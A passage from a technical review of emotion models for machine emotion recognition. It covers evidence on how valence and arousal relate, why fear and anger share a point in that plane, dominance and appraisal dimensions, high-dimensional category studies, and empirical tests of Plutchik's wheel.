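| Their most recent emotion, from memory | 1,417 | V, steeper for pleasant | 8% |
| Emotional pictures, person by person | 264 | V, steeper for pleasant | 18% |
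| 16 pictures spread evenly over the plane | 131 | Slightly rising line | 9% |
| Nine modern paintings | 167 | V, steeper for pleasant | 3% |
| Daily life in Europe | 80 | V, nearly symmetric | 1% |
| Daily life in the United States | 349 | V, steeper for pleasant | 1% |

Seven of the eight datasets showed a V-shaped relation between valence and arousal, and none consistently supported the theory of optimal arousal. But the V explains little except in ratings of emotional pictures, where it may partly result from the choice of pictures. The standard collection has many exciting and horrifying photographs but few that are intensely pleasant and calm. When researchers chose 16 pictures to cover the valence-arousal plane evenly, the V disappeared.

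The daily-life studies are the most relevant to ordinary feelings. In the European study, a wristwatch beeped nine times a day for a week, and each time the wearer marked a position on a valence–arousal grid. In the American study, a palmtop computer prompted people about ten times a day for a month to rate how well each adjective in a list described their current feeling. In both studies, how good or bad people felt was, on average, almost unrelated to how activated they were.

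The averages also hide large differences between people. In all five datasets with repeated ratings from each person, individuals showed nearly every possible relation between valence and arousal. Most participants mainly felt stressed or irritated when they felt bad and excited when they felt good. Others felt relaxed when they felt good and down when they felt bad, so their arousal fell as their feelings grew stronger. For a third group, valence and arousal were unrelated.

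These differences are probably not just noise, since some of them correlate with personality and culture. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience Varies With Personality* (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2017) reports that, among Belgian students asked about recent events, extraverts tended to feel good when they were highly aroused, while people high in neuroticism tended to feel bad when their arousal was low. In a second study, the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal was steep in Canada and Spain, shallower in Japan and Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong.

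### Thirty-three societies

In *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe* (2023), Yik, Mues and colleagues tested the same curves on 8,590 university students in 33 societies, using 25 languages. Each student recalled the clearest moment of the previous day and used a list of adjectives to rate how they had felt.

In 14 societies arousal rose in a straight line with valence, and in 16 it rose more steeply on the pleasant side than on the unpleasant side. Neither independence nor a symmetric V fitted best in any sample. Across all the students pooled, arousal rose with pleasant feeling and was flat across unpleasant feeling. Someone recalling a good moment was probably energetic, but someone recalling a bad one could have had any level of arousal. Valence explained from 5% of the variance in arousal in Finland to 43% in Beijing. A single curve for everyone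 explained 19%, and letting the curve vary by society raised this only to 25%.

The flat result on the unpleasant side needs some caution because only 1,589 of the students recalled an unpleasant moment, and almost nobody in Oman did. The words for high arousal included "determined" and "activated", which sound positive in English, and the final scale had only one word for low arousal. Yik and colleagues accept that the choice of words and the tendency to remember good moments may explain part of the result. Either could make arousal look more pleasant than it is. The finding that a model with independent valence and arousal fits nowhere should therefore count for less than the finding that the link between them is modest in most places.

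### Whether people can tell the two apart

Kron and colleagues went further, arguing that arousal ratings of emotional pictures mostly recover information lost when valence is rated on a single scale. In their example, an erotic photograph and a photograph of a mushroom have the same neutral valence rating and differ only in their arousal ratings. But when people rate pleasant and unpleasant feelings on separate scales, they report clear feelings of both kinds for the erotic picture, which had cancelled out on the single scale.

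In their 2013 experiment, 30 students looked at 72 pictures. Each student rated half of them for valence and arousal and the other half for pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately. Ordinary valence had a correlation of only −0.13 with arousal, which looks like independence. The sum of the pleasant and unpleasant ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with arousal, and their difference had a correlation of 0.96 with valence. So, roughly,

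valence = pleasant − unpleasant

arousal = pleasant + unpleasant

The wedding and the empty car park, which had the same valence, now differ in arousal, at 8 and 0.

In *Are Valence and Arousal Separable in Emotional Experience?*, Kron, Pilkiw and colleagues (2015) then had 30 students rate every picture on all the scales. The sum of the pleasant and unpleasant ratings now correlated with arousal at 0.88, about as well as arousal ratings from one sample correlate with those from another. Arousal ratings did not improve predictions of skin conductance once the pleasant and unpleasant ratings were known. The students also rated the overall strength of their feelings. Pleasant and unpleasant ratings explained 96% of the differences between pictures in strength, and arousal added 1.5%. Within individuals, arousal added 4%.

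The procedure may have contributed to this result. Students first rated the overall strength of their feelings, then made the other three ratings on similar scales, which worked like volume knobs. This could have encouraged them to treat arousal as another word for strength. But the procedure can't be the whole explanation, because the 2013 experiment used the standard arousal scale, with calm at the bottom, and still found a strong link.

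The formula fits less well outside the laboratory. Under it, arousal can never be lower than the strength of valence, so someone deeply contented in front of a fire would have to be highly aroused. It also predicts a sharp V-shaped relation between valence and arousal in everyday life, because the 2017 study of randomly chosen moments found that people seldom have more than one feeling at once. When either the pleasant or the unpleasant rating is zero, their sum equals the strength of valence. Yet in the two daily-life datasets valence explained only about 1% of the variance in arousal. Kron and colleagues accept that lasting moods may differ from reactions to pictures, that their account leaves Thayer's energy and tension unexplained, and that people can feel aroused without feeling good or bad, for example while running in a park. They claim that people cannot easily separate arousal from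 the rest of an emotional reaction.

Even if arousal is only the sum of a pleasant and an unpleasant rating, a machine still needs two outputs. The sum and the difference contain the same information as the two ratings, because half their total is the pleasant rating, and subtracting that from the sum gives the unpleasant one. The argument is about what the second number means, so it gives engineers no reason to drop it.

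### What the link means for a machine

A system can get a good score for arousal without detecting any activation if its test data have a strong V. Suppose it knows the valence label of every item, guesses arousal from the best-fitting curve, and rescales its guesses to match the mean and spread of the arousal labels. Its CCC is then the square root of the share of variance explained. The figures above give a CCC of 0.58 for the averaged pictures, 0.66 for the students in Beijing and 0.10 for daily life. An arousal CCC of 0.6 would therefore be impressive for daily life but nearly worthless for the other two. All these figures come from self-reports, and observer labels may behave differently, so engineers should fit the same curve to their own labels before interpreting a score.

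People also differ in how their arousal changes with valence. Suppose Ana gets livelier as she gets happier, while Ben gets calmer as he gets happier, so that at a valence of 2 her arousal is 1 and his is −1. If a system is trained on equal numbers of people like each of them and its only evidence is a cheerful message, its best prediction is 0, which is wrong by a full point for both. The error is smaller when the system has direct evidence of arousal, such as a loud voice, because it then relies less on the average relation between valence and arousal.

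Moving a system between countries could cause the same error for whole groups. If it learned from Canadians that strong feelings come with high arousal, it would tend to overestimate the arousal of users in Hong Kong. Adjusting the system to each user would help, but people in the two daily-life studies gave an average of 59 and 201 reports each, more than most users would tolerate.

### Independence as a frame

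Defenders of the valence-arousal plane can accept that the two dimensions are correlated. Height and weight are correlated, and doctors still measure both, because people of the same height differ a lot in weight. On this view, independence means that a state can occur anywhere on the plane, though some regions may be much more crowded than others. Russell made this argument in 1980 about his students' ratings of their own moods.

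The data mostly support this defence. Even in Beijing, where the link was strongest, knowing a student's valence reduces the typical error in guessing their arousal by only about a quarter. Yik and colleagues call independence an approximation, but conclude that valence and arousal have a fair amount of it and that any combination of the two remains possible for an individual. Kuppens and colleagues conclude that describing affect requires a separate arousal axis.

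The claim that arousal is distinct from valence should be open to refutation by evidence short of a perfect correlation between them. One possible test is whether some combinations of valence and arousal never occur. If arousal were only the strength of valence, nobody would be serene, deeply bored or neutrally surprised, but people report all three.

None of this resolves Thayer's objection, because the comparison with height and weight assumes that arousal is a single quantity. Asking raters about energy and tension separately would address it directly, but would add a question per clip. One arousal score is probably enough for choosing music to jog to but not for monitoring drivers, since a driver who is both tense and exhausted may get the same middling score as one who is at ease.

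## Emotions that share a point in the plane

Two quite different emotions could have the same valence and arousal values, even if both scales were flawless. Fear and anger are the standard example, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

Anger and fear were already close together in Russell's 1980 data. When his 36 students sorted emotion words into eight categories, 21 put "angry" under arousal and 22 put "afraid" under distress. Treating each vote as an arrow, as Russell did, gives "alarmed" an angle of 96.5°, "angry" about 99° and "afraid" about 118°. On a circle of radius 1, "angry" and "afraid" are 0.33 apart, while opposite words are 2 apart. The circumplex formula predicts an ideal correlation of 0.95 between "angry" and "afraid". The students' reports of their own moods fit that prediction badly because anger and fear fell into separate components.

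### A threat and a victim

A man leans over a hospital reception desk, shouting, and the receptionist has backed against the wall. A camera system predicts valence and arousal for both of them on scales from 1 to 7. Both feel terrible and agitated, so each scores 2 for valence and 6 for arousal. Even if the system's predictions were always right, with a CCC of 1 on both scales, a security guard could not tell from its output which of the two needs help. A bigger network or more recordings would not change this, because the training labels don't record the difference between his emotion and hers.

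Real fear and anger do not always coincide so exactly. Huo and Ge (2025), in *VAD-Net*, wanted to read students' faces during online lessons, and gave each common expression a position on three scales from −2 to 2, for valence, arousal and dominance. Anger and fear both have a valence of −2, but anger has an arousal of 1.2 and fear 0.5. These positions are rough, and they make surprise a clearly unpleasant emotion, which it often isn't. They do give an idea of the distances:

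| Pair | Distance on the valence–arousal plane | Distance with dominance added |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and fear | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| Anger and disgust | 0.20 | 2.01 |
| Fear and disgust | 0.73 | 3.09 |
| Anger and surprise | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The distance between two emotions' typical positions matters because individual cases scatter around those positions. Suppose that angry and frightened faces are equally common, and that each scale has a standard deviation of 0.7 within each emotion. Someone who knew a face's exact valence and arousal could then guess the emotion correctly at most 69% of the time. Knowing its dominance as well would raise this limit to 81%.

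### Dominance

In 1974, before Russell proposed his circular model of emotion, he and Albert Mehrabian published scales for pleasure, arousal and dominance. The third scale can separate emotions that share a point in the valence-arousal plane. Anger is dominant and fear is submissive in this model, so an angry person might score 6 for dominance and a frightened person 2. In 1977 they found that dominance explained a small but significant share of the variance in other affect scales beyond what pleasure and arousal explained.

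A third dimension can explain little variance and still matter for many applications. Variance is a total over all the states in a study, and most of the differences in a long list of moods are between feeling good and feeling bad. A dimension that matters mainly among unpleasant, activated states adds little to that total, even though it is the only difference between the states at the reception desk. The first premise of the case for valence and arousal, that a third dimension adds little, can therefore be true while the fourth, that two coordinates keep what an application needs, is false.

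Dominance has its own problems as a target. Huo and Ge added valence, arousal and dominance ratings to FER2013, a set of 35,887 small grey pictures of faces. They have labelled 18,262 so far, leaving out images that did not meet their requirement for consistency. Dominance was harder than valence or arousal for both the annotators and the network. One reason they give is that a face may not show social status. They still want to use dominance in teaching, because they think it reflects how well a student commands the material. It could help distinguish a student who is lost from one who is annoyed at the slow pace, even if both look equally unhappy and restless.

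It is also unclear how dominant an angry person should be rated. Huo and Ge give anger a value of −1, on the submissive side, which contradicts the 1974 model. Both choices make some sense. The airline passenger who has waited forty minutes has no control over the queue, which is partly why he is angry, but he is forceful towards the agent who finally answers. A rater who sees only the word "control" has to choose which of these to rate.

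### Four dimensions in the meaning of emotion words

Most of the studies behind the two-axis model asked people how similar emotion words were, or how well adjectives described their mood. In *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, Fontaine, Scherer and colleagues (2007) instead asked what each word implies, using 144 features that covered six components of emotion: appraisal of the event, bodily changes, expressions, urges to act, subjective feelings, and attempts to regulate the emotion. For "fear", the features might include a pounding heart and a wish to run away.

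A study of emotion words in three languages found that their meanings needed four dimensions in each language. In order of importance, these were pleasantness, potency or control, activation, and unpredictability. Activation ranked below potency, which the valence-arousal plane leaves out. *The global meaning structure of the emotion domain*, by Fontaine and Scherer, reports the same order but names the dimensions valence, power, arousal and novelty. According to *Mapping Emotion Terms into Affective Space* (2016), the fourth dimension mostly separates surprise from other emotions.

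The design partly explains the result. If many of the questions ask whether a person could control an event, or wanted to attack or flee, the answers will contain a dimension of control. Russell's 28 adjectives were unlikely to reveal such a dimension. Neither list is neutral, but the features seem closer to what people mean by "anger", since hardly anyone would define it as feeling bad and energetic. However, this evidence, like most of Russell's, is about words.

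### Appraisal profiles

Adding dominance separates anger from fear, but it does less for other unpleasant emotions. Appraisal theorists, Scherer among them, describe an emotion by how the person evaluates an event, which gives several questions instead of one. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and four passengers are all upset and agitated, with a valence of 2 and an arousal of 5:

| How the passenger sees the event | Whose doing is it? | Can the passenger change the outcome? | Likely emotion |
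|---|---|---|---|
| The airline sold more seats than it had | The airline's | Yes, by insisting | Anger |
| He may miss his operation tomorrow | Nobody's in particular | Not that he can see | Fear |
| Colleagues will learn that he ignored the warning emails | His own | No | Shame |
| His mother will be alone on her birthday | His own, for booking the last flight | Partly, by phoning her | Guilt |

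A frightened passenger and an ashamed one both feel powerless, so their dominance scores would be about the same. They differ in who or what they hold responsible for the situation. These patterns are only typical, since anger usually involves blaming someone, but people also get angry at the weather.

Appraisals are difficult targets because they are about the event that caused the emotion, and a recording may contain little information about that event. A voice can sound helpless, but tone alone probably can't convey that the speaker ignored warning emails. Text is more promising because people often write down such details. Each appraisal also adds a question to the rating form, and outside raters have to guess the answer.

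### Twenty-seven varieties of feeling

Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, tried to count the emotions that people distinguish. They collected reports of the feelings that 2,185 short videos produced. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, a re-analysis of the data, reports that 853 people took part, some answering yes or no to each of 34 emotion categories and others rating the clips on 14 nine-point scales such as valence and arousal. The clips reliably produced 27 varieties of feeling, with no sharp borders between them. Anxiety shaded into fear, fear into horror and horror into disgust, and calmness led through aesthetic appreciation to awe.

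Categories such as amusement captured the reports better than valence and arousal did. *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion* (Cowen and Keltner, 2018), a later reply to critics, adds that the 34 categories contained most of the information in the 14 scales, while the scales missed much of the information in the categories. This goes further than the objection about fear and anger, because it suggests that adding a few more general scales to valence and arousal would not solve the problem.

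The figure of 27 depends on how they counted. They used split-half canonical correlation analysis, which divides the viewers into two halves and looks for a weighted mixture of the 34 categories on which both halves agree about the clips. It then looks for another mixture, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the halves agree no more than expected by chance. A dimension counts if people agree on it, however little of the variation it explains. With 2,185 clips, a correlation of about 0.04 between the halves would pass an ordinary significance test.

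Critics argued that the method mostly confirms the categories the researchers began with. Cowen and Keltner answered that it estimates the number of dimensions from the data, and that ordinary factor analysis ignores how reliably people report a single category, so it can't discover that people report awe differently from everything else. They are right that the method doesn't fix the answer at 27. But the form had 34 boxes, so the analysis could find at most 34 dimensions. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers found the clips by searching the web for keywords for those same 34 emotions, which makes the clips likely to produce many of them. The analysis also used averages over viewers, so it does not show that any one viewer makes all 27 distinctions.

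Two of Lin's colleagues, Yanting Han and Ralph Adolphs, had earlier shown people the same clips and found three dimensions: valence, arousal and a new one they called generalizability. They used 28 continuous scales and ordinary factor analysis, and checked the result on held-out data. Lin and colleagues think much of the difference from Cowen and Keltner's result comes from the rule for keeping a dimension. Han and Adolphs kept dimensions that explained a good part of the variance, while Cowen and Keltner kept those that people could reliably tell apart. Lin and colleagues call both approaches defensible.

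The second rule is more relevant to choosing a target, because an application has to separate particular states whether or not the separation explains much variance overall. But it is probably too lenient, since a distinction that shows up only in the averaged answers of a dozen viewers may be too faint for any practical use. The number of dimensions also seems to vary between people. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) cites a brain-imaging study that used 80 emotion categories and found between 18 and 36 dimensions, depending on the participant.

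### Thirty dimensions from millions of comparisons

Any rating form limits the possible answers in advance. *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* (Du, Lu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) instead had AI models compare 2,180 videos from the same collection. In each trial, a model received three clips and picked the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. One model read descriptions of the clips and another watched them, and together they made more than 12 million choices.

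An algorithm then gave each clip 30 numbers, none of them negative, and adjusted these to predict the choices. For clips i, j and k with lists of numbers x, the probability that a model picks k as the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)]

where x_i·x_j means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose there were only two dimensions, one for fear and one for adoration. Two frightening clips have the numbers (2, 0) and (1.5, 0), and a clip of a kitten has (0, 2). The frightening pair has a product of 3 and the other pairs have 0, so the probability of picking the kitten is e³/(e³ + 2), or 91%. With real clips, predictions stopped improving at about 30 dimensions.

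An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025), describes the dimensions in more detail. Many dimensions combined an emotion category with a general scale, including 13 of the 30 from the model that watched the videos. One was associated with both fear and low safety, and another with anger and disappointment, so fear and anger fell on different dimensions without anyone supplying the labels. A cluster of unpleasant, high-arousal dimensions appeared in both models and in both sets of human ratings. The plane therefore looks like a coarse map of a larger space, on which that cluster takes up only a small area.

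The full vocabulary has thirty dimensions, but the model that took the videos as input needed only one to four per clip to keep 95 to 99% of the accuracy.

The similar numbers make the study look like stronger support for Cowen and Keltner than it is. It used their clips, so it kept any variety that came from gathering clips for 34 emotions. The models' choices may also reflect what a clip shows as well as how it feels. For instance, the dimension for adoration was highest for cute animals. The models learned from human language and images, so they mainly reproduce conventional ideas about which scenes go with which emotions. Du and colleagues collected about 30,000 choices from 100 people to compare with the models' choices, which is a useful check on perceived emotion but hardly a check on what the viewers felt.

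### Russell's reply

In 1980, before most of these studies, Russell wrote that dimensions beyond pleasure and arousal each explained little, that researchers disagreed about what they meant, and that they described people's beliefs about an emotion's causes or consequences. On this view, dominance is the thought "I can handle this" and novelty is the thought "I didn't expect that". Fontaine's features included appraisals and urges to act, so Russell would expect them to yield a dimension of control.

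The later theory of core affect generalizes this reply. It predicts that people in different emotional episodes, like the man and the receptionist, can have the same core affect and so share a point on the plane, because core affect is only one part of an episode. Dreisbach (2022), in *Using the theory of constructed emotion*, takes a similar view, in which core affect is part of every conscious experience and a specific emotion is a category whose members vary widely. Someone doing a crossword also has a position on the plane, so having a position does not show that a person is having an emotion.

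The later version of the theory avoids the objection by dropping Russell's 1980 claim that any affect word could be defined as some combination of pleasure and arousal. "Angry" and "afraid" are counterexamples to that claim, and by 2003 Russell accepted that the 1980 model did not adequately explain the differences between such emotions.

Moods that are about nothing are a harder case for Russell. Suppose one person wakes up irritable and another wakes up anxious, for no reason either could name. Both moods are unpleasant and tense, yet they feel different, and beliefs about an event's causes or consequences can't explain the difference because neither mood is about an event. Russell could say that the irritable person notices a readiness to snap and the anxious one a readiness to startle, and that these urges to act lie outside core affect. That may be right. But if he can assign every felt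 difference to some other part of the episode, it is hard to say what observation would count as evidence for a third dimension of core affect.

In Russell's account, core affect is one ingredient of fear, so a system that predicts core affect perfectly has still predicted only one ingredient of fear. This may not count against the theory, but it does limit valence and arousal as targets for emotion recognition. An engineer who cites Russell for the two axes should describe the system's output as core affect and use something else to identify the emotion.

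### Four uses

Two coordinates are enough for an application if any two people at the same point should get the same response. Whether they are enough therefore depends on the application:

| Use | Two people at the same point | Should they get the same response? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing music | An angry commuter and an anxious one | Usually |
| Watching a driver's alertness | A driver furious at a lorry and one frightened by ice | For a drowsiness warning, yes |
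| A care robot's reply | A resident who is afraid of being alone and one who is angry at being woken | No |
| Handling complaints | A caller who wants a refund and one who is afraid of missing a connection | For an alarm, yes, but not for a reply |

Choosing music is the easy case because slow, quiet tracks are a reasonable guess for both commuters, and they can skip a track if the guess is wrong. Some people want sad music when they are sad and others want cheering up, but a label for the emotion would not show which a person wants.

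A drowsiness warning depends on alertness, so it hardly matters that fear and anger have similar valence and arousal. A more serious problem is that one arousal score combines tension and energy. If the car is also meant to help with bad driving, the difference between fear and anger matters. An angry driver might need advice to keep back from a lorry, while a frightened one might need a route that avoids ice.

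Fear and anger can share a point in the plane but call for opposite responses. When a nursing home resident is distressed and agitated at three in the morning, a care robot should come closer and talk to her if she is afraid of being alone, but leave if she is angry at being woken. A wrong guess makes things worse. A dominance score or the label "fear" would help, but even a perfect category system would not be enough. She may be afraid of the robot itself, and coming closer would then frighten her more. The robot also needs to identify what she is afraid of, using what she says and what is happening in the room.

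Valence and arousal are enough to decide when to alert a call centre supervisor, but not where to route a call. Suppose that 60% of an airline's callers with a valence of 2 and an arousal of 6 are angry and want refunds, and the other 40% are frightened and need a new flight. A rule that uses only these two numbers can send at most 60% of these callers to the right desk, however accurate the numbers are. The caller's words usually provide the missing information, since someone who keeps asking whether she will still make her connection is unlikely to want a refund first.

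## Discrete emotions and Plutchik's wheel

A system that predicts emotion names can separate the angry caller from the frightened one, because it has a different word for each. Everyone uses such words, including Russell, but many psychologists also think emotions are discrete, meaning that each word on a short list names a separate kind of state with its own causes, function and signs in the face, body or behaviour. On this view, a person can be mildly angry, or angry and frightened at once, but there is no state halfway between anger and fear in the way that lukewarm is halfway between hot and cold.

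In 1972 the American psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and argued that people in every culture produce and recognise their facial expressions. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp studied emotion in the brains of mammals. Weak electric currents at certain places deep in the brain made animals attack, flee or explore. Animals would also work to turn some of these currents on and others off, which Panksepp took as evidence that they felt something. He concluded that mammals share seven emotional systems, which he named in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY.

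### Eight emotions for eight problems

In *A General Psychoevolutionary Theory of Emotion*, the American psychologist Robert Plutchik (1980) argued that every animal has to find food, avoid injury and reproduce, so evolution should have produced a small number of basic reactions to these recurring problems. He described each primary emotion as a chain that begins with an event and ends with an effect that helps the animal survive.

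| Emotion | Event | Interpretation | Behaviour | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Threat | "Danger" | Running or flying away | Protection |
| Anger | Obstacle | "Enemy" | Biting, hitting | Destruction |
| Joy | Potential mate | "Possess" | Courting, mating | Reproduction |
| Sadness | Loss of a valued person | "Isolation" | Crying for help | Reintegration |
| Trust | Group member | "Friend" | Grooming, sharing | Affiliation |
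| Disgust | Gruesome object | "Poison" | Vomiting, pushing away | Rejection |
| Anticipation | New territory | "What's out there?" | Examining, mapping | Exploration |
| Surprise | Sudden new object | "What is it?" | Stopping, alerting | Orientation |

The feeling of fear or joy is only one link in the chain, between the interpretation and the behaviour. Plutchik therefore thought that researchers have to infer an emotion from several kinds of evidence, without giving special priority to a person's own report. He gave the example of a 1962 experiment in which students who had been provoked rated themselves as more happy than angry. It later turned out that many of them were angry but feared losing two extra points on an exam if they admitted it. For someone who wants to measure core affect, however, a self-report label is about the most direct evidence available.

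The chain can also be interrupted, since a frightened person may not run if they are tied up or value bravery. Allowing for this makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a frightened person who stays put is not evidence against it. The functions are also narrower than the everyday meanings of the emotion words. Joy at passing an exam has little to do with mating, and readers have to take it on trust that the same mechanism produces joy in both cases.

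The table lists the emotions in opposed pairs. Anger leads to attack and fear to flight. Joy goes with gain and sadness with loss. Trust means taking something in and disgust means getting rid of it, while anticipation concerns what is predictable and surprise what is not. Plutchik combined these oppositions with the idea that some emotions resemble each other more than others (anger is more like disgust than like surprise). A circle can show both opposition and resemblance. The order around it is joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger, and anticipation.

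Plutchik added intensity as a third dimension, which turns the circle into a cone. Terror, fear and apprehension are one emotion at three strengths, and so are rage, anger and annoyance. The familiar flower-shaped wheel is the cone laid flat, with strong emotions in the middle and weak ones towards the edge. Russell's plane instead places mild feelings near the centre.

Plutchik treats all other emotions as mixtures of the eight basic ones. Joy and trust give love, anger and disgust give contempt, and anticipation and joy give optimism. The eight emotions make 28 pairs, of which 8 are neighbours, 8 have one emotion between them, 8 have two, and 4 are opposites. According to *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018), Plutchik thought neighbours were very likely to occur together, pairs with one emotion between them were less likely to, and pairs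 with two seldom did. Anyone with enough labelled examples can test this by counting the pairs.

### A circle without a valence axis

The wheel looks like Russell's circle, and people easily confuse the two. A textbook caption, Macmillan's *A model of primary emotions*, warns that the models come from different observations and premises and are not directly comparable. They can at least be laid side by side. Neighbours on the wheel are 45° apart, and Russell's sorting study gives angles for similar words:

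| Pair | Angle on Russell's circle | Angle on Plutchik's wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Joy ("happy") and sadness ("miserable") | 181° | 180° |
| Joy ("happy") and anger ("angry") | 91° | 90° |
| Joy ("happy") and fear ("afraid") | 110° | 90° |
| Anger ("angry") and fear ("afraid") | 19° | 180° |

Russell's circle and Plutchik's wheel nearly agree, except on anger and fear, which are close neighbours for Russell and opposites for Plutchik. They can both be right, because Russell's circle orders states by how they feel, while Plutchik chose his opposites by what an animal does. When a man shouts at a frightened hospital receptionist, the two feel similarly bad and similarly agitated, but he is advancing and she is backing away.

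Plutchik's wheel places anger opposite fear, though both are clearly unpleasant. Opposite points on a circle have opposite coordinates on any axis through its centre, so if anger scores −0.5 on some axis, fear scores +0.5. No axis through the centre can therefore give the right valence for both. The wheel orders kinds of emotion by similarity and opposition, and its positions cannot stand in for valence and arousal scores. The speculative paper *Quantum core affect. Color-emotion structure of semantic atom* states that joy and sadness differ in valence, as do trust and disgust, but anger and fear do not, nor do anticipation and surprise.

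The same geometry makes the wheel a poor target for regression. Anger and fear are opposite each other on the wheel, so the average position for someone who felt both equally would be the centre. The sensible target is eight separate outputs, one for each emotion, with the circle as extra information about how they are related.

### Order, opposites and blends

Plutchik and Hope Conte tested the circle in 1978. Judges compared emotion words with three reference words on a seven-point scale from "identical" to "completely opposite", and the researchers converted the ratings to angles, with 180° for opposite and 90° for unrelated. The 40 words they sampled spread around the whole circle, in almost the order Plutchik had proposed in 1962.

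In a second test, judges rated the same 40 words on 20 of Osgood's scales for word meaning. Two factors accounted for 88% of the variance. Almost all the words fell near the edge of a circle, and their angles correlated at 0.90 with those from the first test.

This is decent evidence that emotion words have a circular order, but weaker evidence for the opposites. Plutchik's examples of words that landed almost 180° apart were "interested" and "disinterested", "affectionate" and "unaffectionate", and "obedient" and "disobedient". Words that differ only by a negative prefix could hardly have landed anywhere else, so these pairs don't show whether anger is the opposite of fear. The evidence for the blends was that judges could name them when they imagined mixing two emotions, such as "envious" for anger with sadness. This does not show that the mixed state contains both emotions.

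The wheel's structure already had some empirical support when the 2018 survey repeated the criticism that it had none, and there are newer tests. In *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association of emotion words*, Iwaki and Takahashi (2026) asked people in Japan about 48 of Plutchik's words, in Japanese. One group of 240 rated how similar the words in each pair were, from 0 to 7, and another group of 229 rated how strongly one word brought the other to mind. The researchers then used a clustering method to find sets of closely linked words. On a measure where 1 means a perfect match with the wheel's petals, the sets based on similarity scored 0.81 and those based on association scored 0.72.

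Those scores are high, but the eight primary emotions did not form eight groups. In the similarity data, joy grouped with surprise, trust with anticipation, and anger with disgust, so only fear and sadness had groups of their own. On the wheel, surprise is next to fear and far from joy. Words from facing petals, which are opposites on the wheel, still got an average similarity of about 2.9 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for words from the same petal. The scale had no end marked "opposite", so people could not report opposition directly, but one would still expect facing petals to score closer to zero.

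When Iwaki and Takahashi asked for only two groups, the words split into pleasant and unpleasant. With three, the unpleasant words split again, into one group around fear and sadness and another around anger and disgust. This early separation of anger and fear supports treating them as different kinds, or at least using a target that can distinguish them.

The blends now have a test of their own. Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, had a language model write 4,731 short scenes, and three annotators answered yes or no for each of the eight emotions. For each pair of emotions the researchers computed

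coupling = log [ P(both) / (P(first) × P(second)) ]

which is zero if the two occur together as often as chance predicts. Undoing the logarithm gives a multiple of chance:

| Pair | Place on the wheel | Frequency compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and disgust | Neighbours | 2.5 times |
| Fear and sadness | One emotion between | 1.4 times |
| Joy and trust | Neighbours | 1.2 times |
| Anticipation and trust | One emotion between | 1.1 times |
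| Joy and fear | One emotion between | 0.11 times |
| Joy and anger | One emotion between | 0.10 times |
| Joy and sadness | Opposites | 0.07 times |

These couplings only partly support Plutchik, although Kotaprolu and colleagues take them as support. Five of the eight neighbouring pairs occurred together more often than chance, and joy and sadness, which are opposites on the wheel, fell furthest below chance. But the other three neighbouring pairs also occurred together less often than chance, including sadness and disgust, which should combine into remorse. Joy with anger and joy with fear fell almost as far below chance as joy with sadness, although neither anger nor fear is joy's opposite on the wheel. A simple rule that pleasant and unpleasant emotions seldom mix would predict the bottom three rows without any circular arrangement. The scenes also came from a language model, so the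 counts partly reflect which emotions it tends to write about together.

Both 2026 studies, one using Japanese word ratings and the other English scenes, found links between fear and sadness and between anger and disgust. They also found a link between trust and anticipation, which the wheel separates. These pairings look more reliable than the exact order of emotions around the wheel.

*The emotional side of taking part in a cancer clinical trial* reports remorse as the most frequent neighbouring pair, with 813 cases, and finds that opposed emotions also occur together. Common emotions will often coincide by chance, so raw counts like these need the correction for chance before they can serve as evidence for or against the wheel.

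### Which list, and how people choose from it

An engineer who wants to predict basic emotions has to choose among competing lists. Ekman's six leave out trust and anticipation, which are on Plutchik's wheel. Panksepp's seven leave out disgust and surprise, and include care and play. *PyPlutchik*, which describes a tool for drawing the wheel, notes that the psychologist Carroll Izard listed twelve, and Cowen and Keltner counted 27 varieties of feeling. This disagreement doesn't prove that there are no distinct kinds of emotion. The theorists used different tests. Ekman looked for a universal facial expression, Panksepp for a brain system and Plutchik for a survival function, and an emotion can pass one of these tests and fail another.

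A second objection is that viewers in the classic face studies chose from a fixed list of words, which Russell argued in 1994 inflates agreement. Suppose a viewer matches Ekman's six words to six faces but recognises only three of the faces. If she assigns the other three words at random, one to each remaining face, she will get one more right on average, for a score of 67%. Ekman's list also has only one clearly pleasant word, so a viewer who can tell only that a smile looks pleasant will still choose "happiness".

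Real recordings, such as those in MSP-Podcast, are often mixed or neutral, which is a further problem for classifiers that must return exactly one label. Even among the scenes that Kotaprolu and colleagues commissioned to convey emotion, 61% carried more than one emotion and 8% carried none. Mixed emotions are consistent with Plutchik's theory, since he thought that people rarely if ever feel an emotion in a pure state. A system with eight yes-or-no outputs can report anger and disgust together, or no emotion at all.

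Such a system can also use what is known about which emotions go together. Kotaprolu and colleagues took the yes-or-no probabilities of seven language models, then adjusted them using how common each emotion was and how pairs of emotions were coupled. The average F1 rose from 46.1 to 47.5 out of 100, with most of the gain coming from the emotion frequencies. They took the couplings from the same scenes they tested on and tuned the strength of the adjustment to the test score, so the benefit on new text would probably be smaller.

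### The constructionist objection

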